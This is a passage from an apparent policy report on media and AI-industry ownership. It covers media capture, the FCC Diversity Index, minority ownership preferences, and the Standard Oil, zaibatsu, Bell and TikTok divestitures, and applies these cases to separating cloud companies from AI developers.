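Even with the subsidy, only 13.3 percent of households read papers from both parties, though about 57 percent lived in a town that had both. Without the subsidy, 2.9 percent read both and 22 percent lived in such a town.

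The model also assumes that newspapers chose their politics mainly for commercial reasons. That may be reasonable for 1924, but it leaves out owners who put politics before profit, as Vincent Bolloré may have done.

### Why many owners are harder to silence

Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat gave a reason to want many owners even if they all hold the same opinions. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006), they modelled a government that pays news organisations not to publish damaging information.

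Suppose five independent newspapers all have proof that a minister took bribes, and a paper that published it alone would earn an extra $10 million. If the other four have agreed to stay silent, the fifth can still earn $10 million by publishing, so the government must pay it that much to stay silent too. The same is true of each paper, so the government must pay $50 million in total. If one company owned all five, it could earn the $10 million only once, and the government could buy its silence for that amount.

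More generally, the government can afford to silence the press if:

*n* × *a* × *τ* < *r*

Here *n* is the number of independent owners, *a* is what one of them would earn by publishing alone, *r* is what the politician would gain from silence, and *τ* is what it costs the government to give an owner one dollar's worth of benefit. *τ* is high if the government must hide its payments, and low if the owner also runs a construction company that can easily receive public contracts. If *a* is $10 million, *τ* is 1 and *r* is $30 million, the government could silence two owners but not five.

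Several assumptions make this protection grow with the number of owners:

- All the owners have the evidence. If only one does, the government has to pay only that one.
- The audience moves to whichever outlet has the story. If each of the five papers could reach only its own fifth of the public, publishing would be worth $2 million to each, and silencing all five would cost the same $10 million as silencing a monopolist.
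- The government has to deal with each owner separately. A censorship law can silence 50 owners as easily as five, and so can a threat to the only printing company they all use.

By Besley and Prat's argument, independent owners have a benefit that the studies of formats and subjects cannot measure. Five independently owned newspapers with the same politics and subjects would be harder to silence than one, even though they would add no variety by those studies' measures.

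### The FCC's Diversity Index

A regulator that limits concentration has to decide how much each outlet should count. In 2003, the FCC created a Diversity Index to help it decide where one company could own both newspapers and broadcasting stations. It adapted the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration in three steps:

1. It gave each medium a weight based on a survey of where people got their local news. Television received about 34 percent and daily newspapers about 20 percent, with the rest going to radio, weekly newspapers and the internet.
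2. It divided each medium's weight equally among the local outlets of that kind, whatever the size of their audience.
3. It added up each owner's shares, squared the totals and summed them.

Suppose a large metropolitan area had 20 television stations and 16 daily newspapers. Each station would count for 34 ÷ 20, or 1.7 percent, and each newspaper for 20 ÷ 16, or 1.25 percent. A student television channel with a few hundred viewers would therefore count for more than the city's leading newspaper. The index would rise by 2 × 1.7 × 1.25, or 4.25 points, whether the leading newspaper merged with the most popular station or the smallest suburban daily merged with the student channel.

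In New York, the index similarly gave a community college's television station more weight than the company that owned the *New York Times*. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court rejected the index partly for this reason. The FCC had considered how people got their news when it compared television with newspapers, but not when it compared one newspaper with another. The court also found that the agency had given the internet too much weight as a source of local news, and criticised it for not letting the public comment on the method. One of the three judges partly dissented, arguing that the court should defer to the FCC on a concept as hard to measure as diversity.

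Weighting each outlet by its audience would have fixed the obvious absurdity, but it would not suit every purpose. A channel that almost nobody watches should count for very little if the aim is to vary what people ordinarily see. But if the aim is to make news hard to suppress, it may count as much as a major newspaper, provided it has the evidence and the public would turn to it for the story. A cap on AI developers would involve the same choice. A little-used model from an independent company adds almost nothing to the range of answers most people receive, but its owner might still refuse a demand that the larger companies had accepted.

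## Did preferences for minority and women owners diversify broadcasting?

In 1978, the FCC began to favour broadcasters from racial and ethnic minorities, expecting their stations to offer different programmes. Surveys later found that minority-owned stations were much more likely than others to aim programmes at minority audiences. Women owners received a smaller advantage, and the evidence that their stations offered different programmes was far weaker. The preferences covered only some licences and sales, and applicants found ways to qualify only on paper.

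### How the preferences worked

The FCC at first refused to give an applicant credit for race without some assurance that it would affect the station's programmes. In 1973, a federal appeals court ruled that a "reasonable expectation" that it would was enough. In May 1978, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Metro Broadcasting, Inc. v. FCC* (1990), the agency adopted a policy that favoured Black, Hispanic, Asian American and Native American owners in three ways.

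The FCC gave minority owners credit in contests for new licences. When several applicants wanted the same frequency, it compared their other media holdings, broadcasting records, planned programmes and other factors. Minority ownership now counted as a "plus", but only if the minority owners would help run the station day to day. In a contest for a television station in Orlando, Florida, Rainbow Broadcasting was 90 percent Hispanic-owned, while Metro Broadcasting had one minority partner with a 19.8 percent stake. The FCC decided that Rainbow's minority credit outweighed Metro's stronger local ties, and gave Rainbow the licence.

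The FCC also allowed "distress sales". Normally, a broadcaster whose fitness to hold a licence was in doubt could not sell its station until the agency had held a hearing. Under the new policy, it could sell before the hearing began if a minority-controlled company bought the station for no more than 75 percent of its market value. This let broadcasters accused of serious misconduct keep much of their station's value. For example, if a station was worth $10 million with its licence and almost nothing without it, the owner could sell it for $7.5 million. An owner who cared only about the expected return would sell if the chance of keeping the licence was below 75 percent.

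A discount did not help buyers who could not raise the rest of the money. Faith Center, which held a television licence in Hartford, Connecticut, arranged two distress sales that collapsed, apparently because the buyers lacked financing. In 1984, the FCC approved a third sale, to Astroline Communications. Alan Shurberg, who had applied to run a Hartford station, lost his chance to compete for the licence and sued.

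The third advantage was a tax certificate, which let an owner who sold to a minority buyer postpone the tax on the profit. Suppose an owner bought a station for $4 million, sells it for $10 million and would ordinarily pay 30 percent tax on the gain. The tax is $1.8 million, which leaves $8.2 million. With a certificate, the owner keeps the full $10 million for now. To leave the seller with as much after tax, a buyer who did not qualify would have to offer a higher price, *P*:

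*P* − 0.3 × (*P* − 4) = 10, so *P* ≈ $12.6 million

The real advantage was smaller, because the certificate postponed the tax without cancelling it. But any willing seller could use it, whereas distress sales required a broadcaster in trouble. Congress repealed the certificate policy in 1995, while Viacom was trying to use it to sell its cable television systems to a company led by Frank Washington, a Black entrepreneur. The sale would have let Viacom postpone hundreds of millions of dollars in tax.

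Women received only a smaller credit than minority owners in licence contests. The FCC's Review Board introduced it in June 1978, reasoning that women also had separate needs and interests but that society had not excluded them as much as it had excluded Black people.

### How much ownership changed

Minority groups made up at least a fifth of the American population throughout this period, but owned very few stations:

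| Year | Stations with minority owners |
|---|---|
| 1971 | 10 of about 7,500 radio stations; none of more than 1,000 television stations |
| 1978 | Less than 1% of all stations |
| 1986 | 2.1% of more than 11,000 stations |
| 1988 | Controlling interest in 3.5%; some interest in 13.3% |

The number of minority-owned stations grew from 10 to roughly 230 by 1986. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from the preferences, because some minority buyers would have acquired stations anyway. They also overstate minority owners' reach, since many entered the industry late and could get only less valuable stations with small audiences.

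By 2007, minority groups owned just under 8 percent of full-power commercial radio stations and women owned 6 percent, both still far below their shares of the population. These figures exclude television, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Change was slow partly because the credit applied only to new licences, when other people already held most of the valuable ones. Distress sales were also too rare to have changed the industry much. In *Metro*, the Supreme Court counted their rarity in the policy's favour, because it meant few other applicants would lose out.

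### The argument over owners' backgrounds

The Supreme Court decided the challenges from Metro Broadcasting and Shurberg together, upholding both the licence credit and distress sales by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that the policies' main purpose was to diversify programmes. The government needed only an important objective and a policy "substantially related" to it, and did not have to show that it was compensating victims of discrimination.

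Brennan noted that the FCC had first banned discrimination in hiring and required stations to consult local groups about their communities' needs. By 1978, it had concluded that minority views were still poorly represented. Ordering stations to broadcast particular programmes would have meant monitoring thousands of them and might have violated the First Amendment. A preference for certain owners let the government influence programming without choosing the programmes.

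The majority predicted that having more minority owners would, as a group, bring more variety to broadcasting. It did not claim that all members of a minority think alike, or that every minority owner would broadcast something different. Brennan compared this reasoning to the rule against excluding racial groups from jury pools. One can think that a jury system without Black jurors lacks some part of human experience without believing that Black jurors always agree with one another.

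But a juror votes directly on the verdict, while a station owner also has to attract listeners and advertisers. In 1985, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had raised this objection to the preference for women. The judges asked whether an owner of Italian descent would choose Verdi over Wagner, whatever the audience wanted. The full court later withdrew that opinion, but the objection still had merit. Studies of newspapers have since found that readers' politics explain much more of a newspaper's slant than its ownership does.

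In her dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected to using race to predict what someone would broadcast. She argued that this equated race with "thoughts and behavior", and that the FCC could not define a viewpoint associated with a race or measure whether broadcasting had enough of it. Without that measure, the preferences could continue indefinitely. A future government could also use the same reasoning against the groups the policy favoured, by deciding that their views were already well represented.

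O'Connor accepted that minority groups owned too few stations and that discrimination was part of the reason. She would have allowed a narrowly designed remedy for discrimination that the government had identified. She objected to using diversity of views as the justification.

Brennan's prediction could be right on average but wrong about many applicants. A survey he relied on found that 65 percent of stations with Black owners aimed programmes at Black audiences. If the FCC had expected this of every such station, it would have been wrong about the other 35 percent. Better statistics cannot settle whether the government may treat individuals differently based on an average, because that is a legal and moral question.

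The Supreme Court overturned the *Metro* ruling five years later, as the reference publisher EBSCO recounts in *Metro Broadcasting v. Federal Communications Commission*. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña*, a 1995 case about highway contracts, the justices held that federal racial preferences must pass the same strict test as those of states and cities. The government must now show that a preference is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. A reasonable prediction that minority owners would broadcast different programmes is no longer an adequate defence, though the Court did not decide whether they do.

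### What the evidence showed

The FCC had collected little evidence of its own on whether its preferences increased the diversity of viewpoints. In the dispute over the women's preference, it admitted that it had assumed they did, without factual support. It opened an inquiry in 1986, but Congress barred it from spending money to continue it or change the policies. The agency closed the inquiry and kept the preferences.

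The largest survey came from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress. In 1988, it analysed data from about 8,720 radio and television stations. The D.C. Circuit reproduced many of the results in *Lamprecht v. Federal Communications Commission* (1992). The table gives the percentage of stations that reported broadcasting programmes for each group, according to how much of the station members of that group owned:

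| Group | Owns more than half | Owns 1% to 50% | Owns none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 79% | 60% | 20% |
| Hispanic people | 74% | 53% | 10% |
| American Indians and Alaskans | 46% | 23% | 4% |
| Asians and Pacific Islanders | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Women | 35% | 35% | 28% |

The differences for minority owners are large, and they are larger when the group owns a majority of the station. One would expect this if control let owners choose different programmes. But unlike the studies of Sinclair and Vincent Bolloré, the survey did not follow stations through a change of owner. Black investors may have been more likely to buy stations that already served Black audiences, perhaps because they knew those audiences well. In that case, some of the difference would have existed before they bought the stations.

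The survey also relied on stations' own definitions of "Black programming" and "women's programming", and it measured their target audience, which is only loosely connected to viewpoint. A station that played soul music and no news could count as a Black station, while a general news programme that covered a police shooting from a new angle might not count at all.

Smaller studies came closer to measuring editorial differences. The Supreme Court cited a study of 3,000 local news stories in Boston, which found that news outlets treated events differently depending on their owner's race. In Detroit, a Black-owned television station featured more Black people as newsmakers and covered racial issues more than a white-owned one did. This fits the prediction, but comparing two stations cannot separate the owner's influence from their other differences.

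Comparing stations with similar audiences removes part of this problem. A University of Wisconsin study found that among radio stations aimed at Black listeners, the Black-owned ones played a wider range of music. In 1981, 13 of the 15 Hispanic-owned Spanish-language radio stations had mostly Hispanic managers. Only a third of the Anglo-owned ones did, and 42 percent had no Hispanic managers. Owners could plausibly influence a station through hiring, but these figures don't show whether the managers changed its programmes.

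Advocacy groups had supplied most of these studies to the Court in support of the preferences and may have left out less favourable research. Still, the studies all found differences in the same direction, and the gaps in the CRS survey are too large to dismiss as noise. The studies are good evidence that minority ownership was associated with more programmes for minority audiences, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase or made political opinions more varied.

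### How the court read the figures for women

*Lamprecht* began when Jerome Lamprecht and Barbara Marmet competed for a permit for a radio station in Middletown, Maryland. Lamprecht had risen from announcer to general manager of a station. Marmet had never worked in radio or television, but the FCC gave her credit for local ties and for being a woman, and awarded her the permit. Lamprecht argued that the preference for women was unconstitutional.

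The D.C. Circuit agreed by two votes to one. Clarence Thomas, who had recently moved from that court to the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion. He used the CRS survey to compare women with the groups whose preferences *Metro* had upheld. Stations with a Black majority owner were almost four times as likely as those without Black owners to broadcast Black programmes, and the equivalent ratio for Hispanic owners and programmes was more than seven. Stations with a woman as majority owner were only one and a quarter times as likely to broadcast women's programmes. Thomas also noted that stations were no more likely to broadcast these programmes when women owned most of the station than when they owned a small stake. The FCC's lawyer conceded that the record contained no evidence of a difference between stations owned by women and those owned by men.

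Chief Judge Abner Mikva, dissenting, thought the court should have deferred to Congress. He argued that even a modest increase in women's programmes supported the preference and that the Constitution set no minimum increase. He also identified two weaknesses in the data. Only 18 percent of the women owners in the survey were managers, although the preference was for women who would manage their stations. The survey also asked only about programmes for particular groups, so it could have missed a different perspective in programmes for a general audience.

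Ratios can make differences from a low starting point look large. The ratio for Asian owners is about eight, twice that for Black owners, but the gap is only 22 percentage points, compared with 59 for Black owners. The gap is more useful for estimating what a preference might achieve. Even if ownership caused the entire difference, transferring 100 stations to Black majority owners would lead 59 more of them to broadcast Black programmes, while transferring 100 to women would lead only seven more to broadcast women's programmes.

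Mikva's criticisms show that the survey could not rule out a larger effect of women owners on viewpoint. But they are not evidence of one, and the gap CRS measured was small.

### Owners on paper

A licence could be worth millions of dollars, so applicants had a strong incentive to present an owner who qualified for a preference. The FCC tried to ensure that such owners had real power. For a distress sale, minority investors needed to own more than half of the company or hold a controlling interest. From 1982, a limited partnership could qualify with a minority partner who held as little as 20 percent, if that partner had complete control of the station. The other partners could supply most of the money if they took no part in running it.

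In licence contests, the FCC looked mainly at who held the votes and how many hours they promised to work. It gave each owner-manager a score:

10,000 × (ownership share) × (weekly hours ÷ 40)²

An applicant's score was the sum of its owner-managers' scores. A sole owner who promised to work 40 hours a week scored 10,000, and one who promised 36 hours scored 8,100. A lead of 1,250 points was decisive, so the owner who promised 36 hours could not make up the 1,900-point difference with credit for experience, local residence or minority status.

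"Ownership share" meant the share of the votes, so investors without votes did not count. In *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit described a company that received full credit although its managing partner held only 10 percent of the equity, for which he had paid $10. The court also described friends who co-owned a station and swore not to consult each other, and wealthy retirees who promised to move to small towns where they had no connections.

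The FCC usually accepted these promises and did little to enforce them. After a year, owners had to report any departure from their plans, but they faced no penalty unless they had lied in their applications. They could also then sell the station to someone who did not qualify for a preference. So even a sincere applicant might own the station only briefly.

A later dispute shows how closely the FCC might have had to examine a company to determine who controlled it. In an auction of wireless spectrum that ended in 2015, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless claimed about $3.3 billion in discounts that the agency offered to very small businesses. The satellite television company Dish Network held an indirect 85 percent stake in each and had supplied most of the money. The FCC considered who ran daily operations, set policy, hired staff, paid the bills and received the profits. It concluded that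 Dish controlled both companies and refused the discounts. The companies fought the decision in court until 2022, when the D.C. Circuit upheld it.

### A preference that fell for want of evidence

Susan Bechtel wanted to build a radio station in Selbyville, Delaware, that would have reached 21 percent more people than the winning applicant's. But she did not plan to manage it herself, so she had little chance under the FCC's scoring system, which favoured owner-managers. The FCC argued that they had stronger incentives to run a good station, took more interest in it and learned more about what the community needed.

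The D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had gathered no evidence of these benefits in the 28 years since adopting the policy. The agency had not even established how long the winners kept managing their stations. Judge Stephen Williams accepted that an agency must sometimes act on a prediction, but held that it must then check whether the prediction comes true. The court struck down the preference as arbitrary, without needing to decide whether it discriminated against anyone. The ruling also eliminated the score to which the FCC had been adding its minority credit.

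Williams argued more generally that even if an owner's characteristic once predicted good broadcasting, applicants would start to imitate it as soon as it won licences. Before the preference, only someone keen to run a station would have promised to work there full time. Once the promise was worth millions of dollars, it was much weaker evidence of that keenness.

### What an AI preference could be based on

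A preference based on the race or sex of an AI developer's owners, like the FCC's for station owners, would face the strict constitutional test, and the broadcasting evidence would not help much to meet it. A station owner could serve a new audience by changing the format or hiring different presenters, but none of the broadcasting studies examined whether a founder's background affects how a company trains an AI model or what the model tells its users.

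That would also be hard to test. The CRS survey covered thousands of stations, so it could compare groups of owners. There are fewer than a dozen leading AI developers, and they differ in their training data, customers, staff and home countries. If only one developer had a certain kind of founder and its model was unusual, researchers could not tell whether the founder was the reason.

A preference for independent businesses would have a more direct justification. The government could favour developers that have no rival among their shareholders and do not depend on a single cloud company for computing power. This would help disperse control without requiring officials to predict what founders believe, and they could check independence from share registers and contracts. But they would have to look beyond shareholder voting rights, as the FCC did when it concluded that Dish controlled two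 supposedly very small businesses.

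## What happened when governments forced companies to split or sell?

Ownership caps and preferences mainly affect who can buy a business next, while divestiture, a forced sale or spin-off, takes a business away from people who already control it. Whether they actually lose control depends on who receives the shares and what ties remain between the separated businesses.

### Standard Oil's shareholders

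Standard Oil had already escaped one dissolution order. In 1892 an Ohio court ruled against the trust through which John D. Rockefeller and his partners ran most of the American oil industry. According to the ABA Journal, Standard pretended to comply by selling 64 of its companies to 20 others that it kept. In 1899 the owners exchanged their shares for shares in a single parent company, Standard Oil of New Jersey.

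The federal government sued, and in *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* (1909), the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found the arrangement illegal. The judges barred the parent from voting its shares in the subsidiaries or receiving dividends on them. They also forbade the defendants to recreate the combination, for example by putting the companies under the same trustees. But they let the parent give the subsidiaries' shares to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The Supreme Court largely upheld the decree in May 1911 and gave Standard six months to dissolve into some 34 companies, as the Cato Institute recounts.

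Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the parent company. The parent owned all of Standard Oil of New York, so he was due a quarter of its shares. The parent also owned about 71 percent of Galena-Signal Oil, so he was due about 18 percent of those shares (0.25 × 0.71). His partners received shares in the same way, and together they could choose each company's directors much as they had chosen the parent's.

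Splitting a monopolist into 34 equal competitors lowers the ordinary Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 10,000 to about 294. The modified index, which accounts for shared owners, stays at 10,000 if the same people own every competitor in the same proportions.

The Federal Trade Commission (1917) investigated after gasoline prices rose 75 to 85 percent in the second half of 1915. It found that the Standard companies had divided the country into 11 sales territories along state lines and did not compete substantially with one another in selling gasoline. A fairly small group of people owned most of the shares in each company. Higher costs and rising demand explained part of the price increase, but the commission attributed some of it to the lack of competition.

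The commission suggested that Congress could forbid the same people to own companies that a court had separated, or let them keep their shares without voting rights. Congress could also hold common owners responsible for what each company did to prevent competition. The commission thought the simplest and most effective policy in the long run would be to put pipelines under different owners from oil wells and refineries.

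In 1923, a Senate committee led by Robert La Follette reported that the companies still divided the market almost as they had before 1911 and still had interlocking shareholdings, according to *Time*. La Follette had long opposed big business, but the commission had found the same pattern six years earlier. As late as 1929, John D. Rockefeller Jr. won a shareholder vote to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana.

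The companies eventually became rivals. *The Growth of Competition Among the Standard Oil Companies* (1967) traces how they came into direct competition between 1911 and 1961, as they expanded beyond their original territories. The change was gradual and had no clear starting date, but the two investigations suggest that competition was still limited ten years after the breakup. Some of the companies have since recombined, as the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)* notes. Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999, descend from Standard's New Jersey and New York companies.

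### Japan's zaibatsu

After the Second World War, the American-led occupation of Japan took the zaibatsu away from their owners. These were groups of companies that a family typically controlled through a holding company. The four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, held about a quarter of the capital of all Japanese companies. The occupation authorities dissolved the holding companies, took the families' shares and sold them widely, giving the companies' employees priority. They also removed family members and many senior executives from their posts. The families received government bonds in return for their shares, but inflation and a new wealth tax took most of the value.

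By 1949, individuals held about 70 percent of the shares in listed Japanese companies. Many needed money and soon sold. Share prices fell, and managers began to worry that outsiders could buy control cheaply. In 1952 a speculator acquired about a third of a property company that owned land around Mitsubishi's old headquarters, and several Mitsubishi companies joined to buy him out.

Japan at first largely banned companies from owning shares in one another, but relaxed the ban in 1949 and again in 1953, after the occupation had ended. Companies from the old groups then bought small stakes in each other. If ten companies each own 3 percent of every other, the other nine together hold 27 percent of each company, although no single holder has more than 3 percent. That is usually enough to stop a hostile buyer when the rest of the shares are spread widely. By 1960, individuals held less than half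 of all listed shares.

The new groups, known as keiretsu, were looser than the zaibatsu, and no family could give orders to all the members. The member companies' presidents met regularly, and a bank within the group often lent to the others, but economists still disagree about how much the groups coordinated business decisions. The divestiture permanently ended the families' control, but it failed to keep ownership dispersed because the new shareholders were free to sell and the government stopped preventing companies from buying shares.

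The occupation authorities also planned to split up operating companies. They named 325 candidates in 1948 but reorganised only 18, because American policy had turned towards rebuilding Japan's economy. Japan Steel became two companies in 1950, Yawata and Fuji, which merged again in 1970. The country's dominant brewer became the companies now called Asahi and Sapporo, which still compete.

### The Bell System

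Until 1984, AT&T's Bell System supplied most American telephone services, with more than 85 percent of the local market, about 85 percent of the long-distance market and 82 percent of the equipment market. Rival carriers and equipment makers could reach customers only by connecting to Bell's local networks. The Justice Department sued in 1974, accusing Bell of refusing these connections.

In a settlement announced in January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its local companies. They became seven regional companies, the "Baby Bells", at the start of 1984, while AT&T kept long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and most of Bell Laboratories. The Baby Bells had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment. A federal judge, Harold Greene, supervised the settlement for the next 12 years.

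Like Standard Oil, AT&T gave the new companies' shares to its existing shareholders. But AT&T had about three million shareholders and no dominant family, so no small group could tell the new local companies, the Baby Bells, to keep favouring AT&T. The share of equipment that the local companies bought from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. Having identical shareholders is therefore a problem mainly when a few of them are large enough to act together. The modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index does not take this into account.

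### Innovation after the break-ups

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimated the break-up's effect on new technology by counting patents. It compared 232 technical fields in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 other fields in the same broad patent categories. In the category for transmitting digital information, for example, error detection was a Bell field and Morse code equipment was not. Patents in both groups followed similar trends in the 1970s, which makes it more plausible that the break-up caused the later difference.

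They measured variety by dividing each field into narrow subfields, such as automatic redialling, and counting those with at least one new patent in a year. The estimates cover 1982 to 1990:

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| American patents in Bell's fields | +19.0% | 7.0% to 31.1% |
| The same, without Bell's own patents | +20.8% | 7.7% to 34.0% |
| Subfields with a new patent | +7.0% | 1.2% to 12.8% |
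| The same, without Bell's own patents | +8.9% | 3.9% to 14.9% |

The increase was about 1,065 patents a year. Companies that already held patents produced 63 percent of the increase, so a large share of the unused talent was in existing businesses that Bell had kept out of the market.

Bell's own patents fell by about 24 percent compared with a "synthetic" Bell, a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched Bell's earlier record. But Bell's successors produced more of the most frequently cited patents than a similar comparison predicted. The 24 percent figure may overstate the drop, because IBM made up 49 percent of the synthetic company. The government abandoned its attempt to break up IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, and that decision could have encouraged IBM to invest more.

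Companies might also have started patenting more of the inventions they would have made anyway, particularly since a new federal patent court opened in 1982. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore checked research spending, which rose from about 4 to 6 percent of sales at telecommunications companies other than Bell's. Patents in Bell's fields still increased by 16.1 percent when the researchers left out software and data patents, which other legal changes had affected.

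This is good evidence that the AT&T settlement as a whole increased innovation. It can't isolate the effect of separate ownership, because the settlement also imposed equal access and let AT&T enter the computer business. Also, a greater variety of telephone equipment did not mean that people heard a greater variety of opinions.

Watzinger and Schnitzer also found that oil-related patents increased by 14.9 percent after the break-up of Standard Oil, but this result is weaker. Records from before 1910 rarely identified the companies that owned patents, so the researchers defined oil-related fields by patents from 1931 to 1940. Fields that became important to the oil industry by the 1930s might have grown anyway as more people bought cars. The researchers suggest that patents increased because oil companies no longer controlled the pipelines that competitors needed, but the Federal Trade Commission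 found in 1917 that pipelines, oil producers and refiners still had shareholders in common.

### The Bell companies merge again

The Telecommunications Act ended the Bell settlement in February 1996. By the end of April, two pairs of regional Bell companies had agreed to merge. One of the buyers, SBC, later acquired two more regional companies and AT&T, whose name it took. Two others became part of Verizon. By the end of 2006, the seven regional companies had become three.

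The mergers did not restore the old monopoly, because AT&T had spun off its equipment business in 1996 and mobile and cable companies now offered other ways to make a call. But companies again owned both local and long-distance networks, and the number of independent regional companies had fallen by more than half within 11 years of the settlement's end.

### TikTok

The TikTok case is the closest to a rule for viewpoint diversity, because the app's recommendation algorithm determines which videos people see. In April 2024, Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or face a ban. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement. A joint venture took over on 22 January 2026, according to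 Caixin Global (2026).

ByteDance had proposed a plan in 2023 that would have left it as the owner. It offered to store Americans' data in the United States, set up an independent board and let American officials examine its code. Fortune (2026) reports that the joint venture largely follows this plan, with Oracle as a partner in both, and that the key difference is ownership. TechInformed gives the division of the shares:

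| Shareholder | Stake |
|---|---|
| Oracle, an American cloud and software company | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Other members of the new investor group | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

The smaller investors include the family office of the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell, according to Chain Store Age.

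ByteDance's stake in the venture is just below 20 percent, the level at which the law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. ByteDance and affiliates of its existing investors together hold half the shares. The affiliates are not obliged to follow ByteDance's wishes, but investors with money in both ByteDance and the venture would have a reason to want the two to cooperate. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reports that the venture has a board of seven. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, is on the board. Although the law was about foreign influence, it brought in MGX, a fund linked to a different foreign government, and an MGX executive is also a director.

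The joint venture promised in its announcement to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, keep it secure in Oracle's cloud and make its own decisions about content moderation. A Chinese official had said in September 2025 that ByteDance would license the algorithm. If so, the venture started with a system that ByteDance had designed. The 2024 law forbids the two sides to cooperate on operating the recommendation algorithm after a sale. Whether a licence breaks this rule depends on how much ByteDance still does. The law leaves that judgment to the president, and Trump declared the deal acceptable.

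ByteDance gave up formal control of moderation and most of the equity, but it may have kept a technical connection. Its companies also kept some U.S. businesses, including advertising and online shopping.

The evidence that TikTok's content has changed since the sale consists mainly of complaints. In late January 2026, users said the app was hiding videos critical of the Trump administration, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced an investigation. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. People were suspicious because the problem followed the sale and Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump, but a coincidental fault would have looked much the same to users.

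A proper test would compare what similar accounts saw before and after the takeover, and use another country's feeds to allow for changes in the news. But that might not reveal an owner's intentions, because an algorithm retrained only on Americans' behaviour would probably recommend different videos even if nobody wanted to change the political balance.

### Separating a cloud company from an AI developer

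Three conditions helped divestiture change who controlled the companies in these cases. The shares went to people who had no connection to the old owners or were too numerous to act together. The separated business could operate without its former parent, and someone with legal authority continued to enforce the separation. All three conditions would be difficult to meet if a government separated a cloud company from an AI developer that depends on its computing power.

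If Alphabet had to put its Gemini models and its cloud business in separate companies, and gave its shareholders matching shares in both, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would hold just over half the votes in each. Control would be as concentrated as it was at Standard Oil after 1911. Amazon has no founder with that much voting power, so a spin-off of its cloud business would be more like the Bell case.

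A sale to outsiders would avoid this problem, but few buyers could afford a whole frontier developer. The likely buyers are other technology companies and state investment funds, which may have stakes in the developer's competitors. Listed shares, such as Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic, are easier to sell to many small investors. Japan found that a government that wants shares to stay dispersed also has to limit who can buy them later.

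The second condition is harder to meet. The Baby Bells owned their networks, had millions of paying customers and could buy equipment from several manufacturers. An independent Gemini company would own its models but would depend on Google's chips and data centres until it had adapted its software and found enough computing power to rent from another company. A court could let the Gemini company take some data centres, but this would defeat the purpose of a law that keeps models and infrastructure apart.

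Selling a minority stake would not end such dependence either, since Anthropic's spending commitments to Amazon would remain after Amazon sold its shares. A court or regulator ordering a divestiture would have to decide which parts of these contracts to keep. Cancelling them might free the developer from its supplier, or leave it unable to train its next model.

The third condition would probably require a version of the equal-access rule, under which a cloud company would have to treat all developers alike. This was simpler for telephone calls, because a network can usually connect one carrier's calls without turning away another's, whereas advanced chips are scarce. If a cloud company has 100,000 chips and five developers each want 50,000, equal treatment could mean 20,000 each, shares based on past use, or a sale to the highest bidders. Equal shares might leave nobody with enough for a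 very large training run, shares based on past use would favour established customers, and a sale would favour the richest. A supervisor would have to choose among these rules and keep checking that the cloud company did not give its favourites newer chips or better service.

Even a well-designed separation might achieve less than the Bell settlement did. Watzinger and Schnitzer caution that the Bell case is a useful model only if a company today controls an essential facility and uses it to exclude competitors. A telephone company that Bell refused to connect had no other way to reach most homes, whereas Anthropic buys computing power from several suppliers. Separation would help most if cloud companies were reserving computing power for their own models while capable independent developers went without. If the real shortage is of chips or electricity, changing who owns the cloud companies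 would not increase the supply of computing power.

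## Do reserved board seats, trusts and foundations change what a company does?

Lawmakers who want internal pluralism can change who sits on a company's board without changing who owns its shares. This avoids having to find a buyer for a frontier developer or cut it off from its computing power. Germany reserves seats for workers on company boards and for social groups on the councils of its public broadcasters. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a body with a public mission the power to choose directors. But a seat or a vote does not guarantee influence. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive and agreed within five days to take him back.

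### Worker directors in Germany

A German stock corporation has two boards. The management board runs the company, while the supervisory board appoints and monitors the managers and approves major decisions. Until 1994, workers' representatives filled a third of the supervisory board at nearly every stock corporation, however small. A reform that August exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for most existing ones. As a result, two similar companies that incorporated a few weeks apart, on either side of the reform, could have different boards for decades.

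Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) used this cut-off in *Labor in the Boardroom* to estimate what worker directors change. They compared stock corporations formed before and after the reform, then made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. If older stock corporations differed from newer ones only because they had started in a different economy, limited liability companies should show a similar gap.

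Jäger and colleagues found that worker directors did not change wages or the share of income that went to labour, even at companies with unusual freedom to set their own pay. They also found no fall in investment. Some economists had expected higher wages, and less investment because owners would keep less of the return. Companies with worker directors had an estimated 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital, such as buildings and machinery, but the published abstract concludes only that shared governance increases investment "if anything". A 2019 version of the study also found that these companies outsourced less work.

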